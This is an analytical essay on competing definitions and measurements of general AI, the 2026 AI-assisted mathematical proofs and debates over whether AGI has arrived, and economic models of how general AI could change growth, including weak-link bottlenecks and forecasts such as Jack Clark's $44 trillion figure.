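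The equal weights are a convention, and a system could score 90 by being slightly weak at everything or by having no long-term memory at all. The scheme also caps each ability at the level of an educated adult. A system that proves a famous conjecture gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that does well in a good school examination, so even the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 would barely change the score, while a lasting memory would raise it more.

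Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) also lists ten faculties, but it does not add them up. They are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults. This would supply the human comparison that *Levels of AGI* needs and that most benchmarks lack. It is mostly a plan so far. DeepMind announced a competition to write tests for the five faculties where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The newest models cannot be placed on this measure until someone has run such tests on them.

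### Who does the adapting?

Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system adaptive to the extent that it does well on a wide range of tasks without any hyperparameters for humans to set. A hyperparameter is a choice that strongly affects the result and that the system does not work out from data, such as how fast it should learn. Kriuk applies the term much more broadly than engineers usually do. If someone has to find the right wording for a prompt or decide which documents the model should see, he counts that as tuning the system.

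On this view, a language model fully meets only one of three criteria for generality. Kriuk fully accepts that it covers an enormous range of tasks. But it adapts to a new task only partly on its own, since a person usually still prompts it, retrains it or connects it to the right data. It also cannot change its own structure, so a large model cannot turn itself into a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) when that would suit a problem better. Kriuk concludes that more computing power has produced "broader narrow intelligence", which he compares to a very long pier that never reaches the other side. He also argues that a frontier model of 2026 needs far more people to build and run it than a narrow model of 2016 did.

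Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores give Kriuk some support, because engineers supplied the feature that made the difference. But he sets a standard that people would struggle to meet. A new employee also needs a briefing and access to the right files, and we don't call her narrow for that. An agent can also write the code for a decision tree, fit it to the data and use it, so it doesn't need to become one. Kriuk's test is most useful for separating a system that needs a sentence of instruction from one that needs a team of engineers for each new customer. He accepts that no existing system fully meets his definition.

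These measures also differ on whether AGI can arrive on a particular date. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a continuum with a theoretical maximum, but no point on it marks human-level AGI. Chollet's efficiency is also a matter of degree, though a test such as ARC-AGI-3 can add a human score to beat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer graded levels, and somebody would have to choose which level counts as AGI. *Levels of AGI* has thresholds, but they are conventions about percentiles, and the DeepMind profile would need a similar convention. Hendrycks and colleagues set a fixed total for AGI, 100 points, and GPT-5 scored well below it. Kriuk's end point of zero hyperparameters is not a threshold for AGI, because he places adaptive systems between narrow and general ones and expects a general system to form its own goals as well. The usual definition, "most cognitive tasks about as well as a human",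 sets a threshold, but "most" and "about" are vague.

### Is there one general ability?

All these schemes leave open whether a machine's abilities are correlated. Psychologists have asked the same about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the idea to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

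He collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, although fewer than half of the possible scores existed. For 19 models he had complete results on five tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these tests that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60 per cent in people.

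Krakauer divided the models by date and compared them on four of the tests. The share fell from 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80 per cent for those of the following six months, and to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that a second factor appeared at that point. Reasoning models were especially good at problems that need a long search, while other models did relatively well at recalling facts.

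The early figure is probably too high, as he acknowledges, because developers build each model to improve on the last. If old models are bad at everything and new ones good at everything, the tests will appear to measure one ability whatever they measure. The late figure rests on only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. (With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.)

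The decline also does not show that models have become less broad, because Krakauer's factor describes the differences *between* models. If every model scored 95 per cent on every test, each would be very broad, but there would be hardly any differences for the factor to explain. His study does give a reason to be careful with arguments of the form "it can do this very hard thing, so it can surely do that easier one".

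### The dispute of early 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, the four San Diego academics define general intelligence as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They think it would be unfair to expect a machine to know everything, master every field or make no mistakes, since no person does. They also don't think general intelligence requires a body, and mention Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice.

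Chen and colleagues then describe three tiers of evidence. At the first, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. At the second, a system wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which very few people do. They hold that the leading models have passed the first two tiers and that nobody should require the third.

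The comparison with individuals is the strongest part of their case, but it leaves out how people become general. An ordinary person cannot do most jobs today, but could learn many of them in a few months and would remember how. The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could not store new long-term memories. Developers partly work around this by having a system write notes for itself. How far notes can replace learning is one real disagreement between those who think AGI has arrived and those who don't.

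In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust competence in new situations, and that good marks on well-known tests are poor evidence of it because developers train their models for the tests. They add that the same behaviour can have very different causes. In research by Quattrociocchi's group, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

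People on the other side also complain about moving standards. The forum post *AGI is Here*, from February 2026, lists what its author thinks they would have required of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2. The list begins with novel reasoning, making new plans and achieving goals, and the author believes the models of February 2026 met it. Both sides can find an old definition that suits them because the old definitions were imprecise.

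Another reply in Nature, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), went further. Vannacci argued that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we can explain what language models do without it because engineers built them to predict tokens. He thinks that establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. No machine could pass this test, because every machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains very little about how it gets a difficult proof right.

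### How long a task can a machine finish?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that language models struggle with long tasks. METR tests this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to a fifth, which makes little difference to a trend this steep.

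By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure had reached its limit about four months before Astra's release. The criticism that models cannot sustain long work already no longer held, at least for software.

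The evidence is much weaker for other work. A 50 per cent success rate would be too low for most jobs, and the tasks a model can do reliably are shorter. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually score, whereas much of a manager's work has neither. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between such clean tasks and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A time horizon also measures the length of the tasks a system can complete within one family, so a 16-hour horizon in programming does not show that the system could run a small shop for an hour.

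### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In their reply to Chen, Marcus and his co-authors played down the first open problems that AI solved, which came from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that some had stayed open only because few people had tried them, and that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques. This view was reasonable in the spring, but from September AI companies announced solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

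Lean is a programming language for proofs, with software that checks that every step follows from the previous ones. People still have to confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the one they care about and that the file matches any accompanying paper, because Lean can't check either.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had shown that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. This question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean proof. In October, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says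 its models may have found two different proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Genewein and colleagues still call this disproof a candidate refutation. The third result was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept this proof private while five physicists examined it, so outsiders could not judge it.

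The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much better support. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which would mean that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems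 rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on the proof, which found no errors.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of a version in ordinary prose as 60,000 pages. Newspapers had reported more than 250,000, a figure from Alpöge that he later called a joke. Within five days Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, had cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026)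 describes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has said that no human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay the prize, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Alpöge made a second claim on 20 November, in a paper about the Navier–Stokes problem that he wrote with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, while Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that a fluid can break down without one. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked that claim, and part of the numerical evidence it depends on was still unreleased.

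### Does a proof of the Riemann hypothesis make a system general?

The Riemann result refutes the objection that AI solves only obscure problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes this point in a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the result forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should work for anything that can be definitely tested. If he is right, they apply very widely, but not to judgements such as how the bank should weigh a borrower's ruin, which no test can settle.

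Claude worked with Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in those parts of the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the same division of labour across November's results, with people setting the agenda, suggesting the first strategies and interpreting the output. The complaint of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models depend on people to frame a task therefore still holds after the autumn's results, but their description of the models' mathematics does not. Yates (2026) rightly limits his claim to mathematics in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*,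 where he says he thinks AI has overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of their mental endeavours.

Business leaders have claimed much more. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the term has no agreed meaning. Huang repeated the claim after Astra's release, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It adds that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a different and more capable model, and that Astra only helped to formalize and check it. The combined abilities of several systems are not evidence that any one of them is general, and by November the public could not test the systems that produced the most impressive results.

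Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out in advance. This makes it fairer than most tests, because Marcus cannot change it afterwards. The two would take success at eight of its ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing long programs without bugs, and turning published proofs into a form that software can check. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and the autumn's Lean proofs are relevant to the proof task. No benchmark has measured anything close to some of the other tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

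Legg, who gave the field its name, also appears to think the announcement premature. In their report, he and his DeepMind colleagues list the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other AI-written mathematical manuscripts among the achievements of 2026. They still describe human-level AGI as a goal that may come within reach in the next decade, and they acknowledge that progress may stall first. DeepMind competes with OpenAI and has little reason to credit it with achieving AGI, but the position is consistent with Legg's long-standing view of intelligence as success across a wide range of environments.

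Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thinks even "AGI" is now too modest a term, and wrote in a post on 22 November that superintelligence is arriving. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his argument that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem ever posed, and that the remaining gaps therefore "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Elon Musk declared the same day that superintelligence had arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* (2026).

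Wang's inference works only if difficulty lies on a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest task can also do every easier one. Deep Blue is a counterexample, since it excelled at chess but couldn't do much easier tasks. The inference is less risky for Claude, which is much broader than Deep Blue, but it still needs evidence from the other tasks. The available evidence looks uneven. Astra can learn unfamiliar games about as well as people can, and it takes on unrelated work without its developers rebuilding it each time. This makes a good case that the *kind* of system has changed since the 2010s. The stronger claim, that such a system does most cognitive work about as well as a person, is plausible for work that arrives as text or code and has an answer someone can check, but it remains unproven for other work.

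The answer also depends largely on whether Wang's "know-how" and "plumbing" are part of intelligence. Chollet could call a system highly intelligent even if it lacks know-how, provided that it picks this up quickly once it starts work. Under a definition based on performance, the missing know-how counts against the system, because an employee who has never learned how the office works does not do the job. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4 per cent for Astra on AutomationBench in the same month as its Navier–Stokes proof.

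## How would general AI change economic growth?

The economic case for a new era depends on machines that could replace workers in general. An economy can add factories, offices and computers by investing more, but not workers, and general AI might remove that limit. A machine that could only prove theorems would hardly change national output, because mathematics is a tiny part of what an economy produces.

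### Production with and without machine workers

Economists often describe production with a formula of this kind:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, equipment and software), and L is labour. A stands for technology, which determines how much the economy gets out of its capital and labour. The exponents match the shares of American income that go to the owners of capital (about 40 per cent) and to workers (about 60 per cent). If the country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 32 per cent, since 2^0.4 is 1.32. A second doubling adds another 32 per cent and costs twice as much as the first. Eventually all new investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment, and any further growth per person has to come from better technology.

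Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds machines that can do anything a worker can. In the example above, his change gives:

Y = A × K^0.4 × (L + M)^0.6

M is the number of machine workers, both AI systems and robots. Once they far outnumber people, doubling K and M together doubles output. Investment no longer brings diminishing returns, because the economy can produce every input that matters.

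With constant returns, such an economy's growth rate would be the share of output invested, divided by the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, minus depreciation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the American capital stock at 3.5 years of output and depreciation at 5 per cent a year. With those figures, an economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow by 25 ÷ 3.5 − 5, or about 2 per cent a year, roughly the current American rate. If better machines halved the capital needed for each unit of output, growth would rise to 9 per cent, and if they halved it again, to 24 per cent.

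Machine labour therefore makes very fast growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce. Korinek also expects technology to improve faster because AI systems and robots would do research, and these improvements would keep reducing the capital requirement.

Korinek's argument also depends on robots. AGI is usually defined as covering only cognitive work, and he assumes that machines able to do any physical job will follow soon after. He admits in a footnote that such robots will probably take more than five years, though he thinks AGI would design them if people had not already done so. Until they exist, M can replace only part of L.

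### Korinek's and Hanson's periods

Korinek uses the same kind of formula to divide economic history into ages. In the Malthusian Age, before the Industrial Revolution, the main inputs were land and labour. Land was fixed but the population could grow, so whenever output rose, the population grew until most people were living at subsistence again. In the Industrial Age, capital became the input that people could keep adding to, and labour became scarce. Output in advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, and average pay has risen with it. Korinek claims that AGI would end the Industrial Age, just as the Industrial Revolution ended the Malthusian Age, because labour would no longer be the scarce input.

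This version of the economic claim is precise because it concerns what limits output. But Korinek drops land from the formula for the Industrial Age and does not restore it in the formula for AGI, even though machine workers would need sites, electricity and metals. If they multiplied as people once did, one of these could become the new fixed input, and returns to investment would diminish again. That might happen only after output had grown enormously, so the objection is more about how long the new age would last than whether it would begin.

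In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

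The data behind this sequence are very weak. Nobody recorded output for most of the period, so researchers multiply rough estimates of population by an assumed income per person. The sequence also contains only two transitions, which is too few to establish a pattern. Nobody has observed the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years either. It requires growth of over 11 per cent a year, and the world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent. Hanson's curve treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry that is still speeding up, but Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2 per cent for 150 years. Hanson said that his results only weakly suggest a new mode within a century. They do show that growth rates have changed a great deal before, which is a reason to doubt that growth must stay near 2 per cent.

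### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in a 2019 NBER volume, makes the main argument against a sudden break. Production needs many different tasks, and a large amount of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend less of their income on them, and the tasks that remain expensive come to limit output. The economist William Baumol described the same process in the 1960s, noting that a string quartet takes as many players as it did in Beethoven's time.

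Charles Jones calls these bottleneck tasks "weak links". He observes that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. In his working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), his example is a computer that can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which one to invert.

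Suppose a worker makes a product by completing 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour. If a machine does 50 of them instantly and at no cost, the worker needs 50 hours instead of 100 and can make twice as many products. If the machine does 90 of them, the worker needs 10 hours and output rises tenfold. In general, if the machine does a fraction f of the tasks this way and the others take as long as before, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − f). The table also shows what happens if the machine is faster than the worker but not instant, and needs the worker's attention while it runs.

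| Share of tasks automated | Output if the machine is 10 times as fast | Output if it is 100 times as fast | Output if the tasks become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. If machines took over one more of the 100 tasks each year at no cost, output would grow by 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the fifty-first and 11 per cent in the ninety-first, and it would double in the ninety-ninth. In the hundredth, the worker would no longer be needed, and labour would stop limiting output. The formula therefore implies a break in growth once AI can do every task, with little sign of it beforehand.

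It also explains how automation could go on for two centuries without growth speeding up. If machines take over 2 per cent of the *remaining* tasks each year, instead of 1 per cent of the original ones, output grows by about 2 per cent a year for as long as this continues. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived steady growth from a similar assumption. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth must therefore explain why it would take over the last tasks faster than earlier machines took over the first.

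Breadth is the most plausible explanation. Narrow tools that together covered every task would have the same effect as one general machine, but many tasks are too rare for anyone to pay to build a tool for them. A general system could learn them as they came up. In the table, a machine that does 90 per cent of tasks ten times faster raises output 5.3-fold, far more than one that does half of them infinitely fast. In the 2025 NBER volume, Benjamin Jones reaches the same conclusion about research. Agrawal and colleagues summarise his chapter as finding that covering many tasks matters more than being superintelligent at a few.

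Without capable robots, general AI would bring a large but finite rise in output. Korinek and colleagues count 62 per cent of American workers in cognitive occupations, which include management, the professions, sales and office work. Some of these occupations, such as nursing, also involve physical work. If everything those workers do became free and nothing else changed, output would rise to 1 ÷ 0.376, or about 2.7 times its present level. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then fall back, because construction, cleaning and care would limit output.

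The figures depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. The simple case assumes that every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, an elasticity of zero. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which means that people buy somewhat more of whatever becomes cheaper. If all the displaced workers also moved to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks would then raise output fourfold instead of twofold, and automating 90 per cent would raise it a hundredfold. Output would still have a limit until the last task was automated. An elasticity above one would remove that limit, because the economy could keep growing by producing more of whatever machines do well. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of one, though these estimates come from broad groups of occupations, not individual tasks. The experience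 of computing favours a low value, because if cheap calculation could replace most other things, the fall in its price since the 1970s should already have produced much faster growth.

### Research as a bottleneck

Many forecasts of explosive growth rely on faster research, because better technology raises output across the economy. Benjamin Jones argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people to adopt inventions. If a drug takes one year to design and nine to test, a machine that designs it instantly shortens the process from ten years to nine. Mathematics has no laboratory stage and software can check the results, which helps explain why AI's most striking discoveries of 2026 were proofs. New regulations and robots that run more experiments could shorten the delays in other fields, but smarter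 software alone would not remove them.

Ideas also get harder to find. Using estimates by Nicholas Bloom and others, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a lasting 10 per cent increase in research spending raises the level of technology by only about 3.5 per cent, and that this takes decades. In their most extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 per cent by 2030.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* projects much larger effects over a longer period. In its simulations, economies in which AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce have a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more over an economy of narrow tools by 2045, while partial use of agents adds much less. This is the weak-link pattern again, with a sharp change in growth near full automation. But the result depends most on how much computing power an agent needs and how much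 computing power the economy buys, and both are hard to predict twenty years ahead.

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that the feedback could in theory go further still. If machines did all production and technology kept improving at a steady rate, growth itself would keep accelerating. If they also did all the research, some versions of the model reach infinite output on a finite date. No physical economy could do that, so the result is best read as a sign that some other limit would take over. (Feedback within AI research itself could be faster than feedback through the whole economy.)

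### Why the forecasts differ

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen forecasts, whose estimates of the effect on yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is at the low end. He took 20 per cent of American tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He also assumed that firms would save 27 per cent of the labour cost on each automated task, which would cut total labour costs by about 1.2 per cent. Since labour makes up somewhat more than half of total costs, productivity would rise by about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

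This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one activity raises national productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Korinek and colleagues use a version of it. In their modest scenario, AI can do tasks that account for 20 per cent of labour costs by 2030, people use it for 20 per cent of that work, and it cuts costs by about 0.30 on a logarithmic scale. Labour's share of income is 60 per cent, so the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7 per cent, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. In their extreme scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14 per cent. The rule is only approximate for large changes, and the exact solution is 13.4 per cent. The twentyfold difference between the scenarios comes entirely from their assumptions about the technology and how widely people use it.

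Acemoglu took his inputs from early studies of chatbots and coding assistants, and he thought the inputs might be too generous because the studies covered tasks that were easy to learn. His estimate of what AI can do now looks too cautious, given what agents can do in software, but his estimate of how much it would be used does not look obviously wrong. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 per cent of American work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Use would have been at about the same level by then if it were rising steadily to Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent in 2034. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so use could still become much higher later.

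High-end forecasts assume full or nearly full automation. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) found that if machines could do every task within twenty years, output would grow by about 18 per cent a year. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, built a model called GATE in which more computing power makes it possible to automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Under the model's standard settings, world output is growing by 30 per cent a year by 2035.

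GATE predicts large effects on growth even before full automation. Cunningham collects passages from its documentation in which growth reaches 12 per cent when machines do 40 per cent of tasks and exceeds 20 per cent when they do 30 per cent, presumably under different settings. One reason growth is so high is that, in the model, a perfectly informed planner decides how much to invest. In 2025 that planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI, roughly four-fifths of America's yearly output. Real investors spent far less, and Erdil has said that he does not expect 30 per cent growth within ten years.

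Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, started from the historical record instead. According to a summary of their Princeton talk (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026), they estimated that automation produced about half of past economic growth and used the same model to simulate the future. Their key assumption is that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. The simulated gains stay modest for a long time. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures of output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

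In their fastest case, which they call "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement of computer chips, growth rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he believes automation will come earlier than Charles Jones assumes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by contrast, concludes from Jones's work that AI's abilities can keep improving very rapidly while total growth hardly changes.

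| Forecast | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years and save 27% of the labour cost | Productivity 0.7% higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation continues much as in the past | Output 4% higher by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines improve at the pace of computer chips in every task | 13% growth a year by 2040 |
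| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does 30% of all work by 2030, mostly alone | 15% growth in the year to 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task within twenty years | 18% growth a year |
| GATE | Computing investment can exceed 10% of world output | 30% growth a year by 2035 |

Coey attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. That seems right for the long-run forecasts, but the two cases that Jones and Tonetti simulate both include weak links, and their results differ because of the pace of automation. The evidence on that pace comes mainly from software, where METR found that the length of task a model can complete doubled about every three months. Nobody has a comparable measure for nursing, construction or management, even though growth in the weak-link model depends most on tasks like these.

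### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that American GDP could reach roughly $44 trillion by 2030, compared with $30.77 trillion at the time. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes this as a rise of almost 50 per cent, but those figures give a rise of 43 per cent, or 9.4 per cent a year for four years.

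The number comes from the extreme scenario in a technical report that Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute. The scenario has a rise of 40 per cent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 per cent a year. Growth starts much lower and reaches 15.4 per cent in the final twelve months, a pace at which the economy would double every four and a half years. The fastest American growth of the dot-com boom was 4.7 per cent, in 1999. Charles Jones, the leading exponent of weak links, is one of the report's five authors and so helped to write the scenario that Clark presented.

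In this scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects and does nine-tenths of them without a person. Economy-wide productivity rises by 13 per cent, but GDP rises by 32 per cent compared with a world without AI, mainly because investors respond to higher returns by building more. Within three and a half years, the capital stock has to be 56 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues concede that this is faster than historical rates of saving would allow, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. This argument is more persuasive for chips than for the power stations needed to run them.

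Clark argued in the lecture that AI is speeding up science, and said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. In the model, nearly all of the extra output comes instead from doing existing office work more cheaply and from the investment that follows. Clark may be right about science, but the $44 trillion is not evidence for his claim. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a probable lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model, reports that more than one outside reviewer also thought they had underestimated how much AI could accelerate technology.

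The figure is also not a forecast in the ordinary sense. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario, and some of their reviewers thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that the model measures what the economy can produce but not whether people can afford to buy it. With nearly one cognitive worker in five unemployed, lost spending could reduce output considerably. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would raise output. Clark used to expect much lower growth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted 3 to 5 per cent, arguing that the physical world resists digital change.

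### Looking for signs in the data

Clark told his audience in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." The economist William Nordhaus had already proposed a way to test such claims. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines the singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because information technology can replace other inputs. If an economy were approaching that point, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a rising share of income and growing faster than output, and computers and software should be making up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. A few trends, such as capital's rising share of income, went in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he concluded the singularity was not near.

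His data predate language models, so his conclusion is weak evidence about 2026, but economists can reuse his tests. In the extreme scenario, all the measures relevant to those tests would change sharply by 2030. Growth in total factor productivity would rise from 1 per cent a year to 7.3 per cent. Capital's share of income would rise from 40 to 55 per cent, and the capital stock would grow about 18 per cent more than output. In the middle scenario, which Korinek and colleagues call "substantial", productivity would grow 2.3 per cent a year and capital's share would be 44 per cent.

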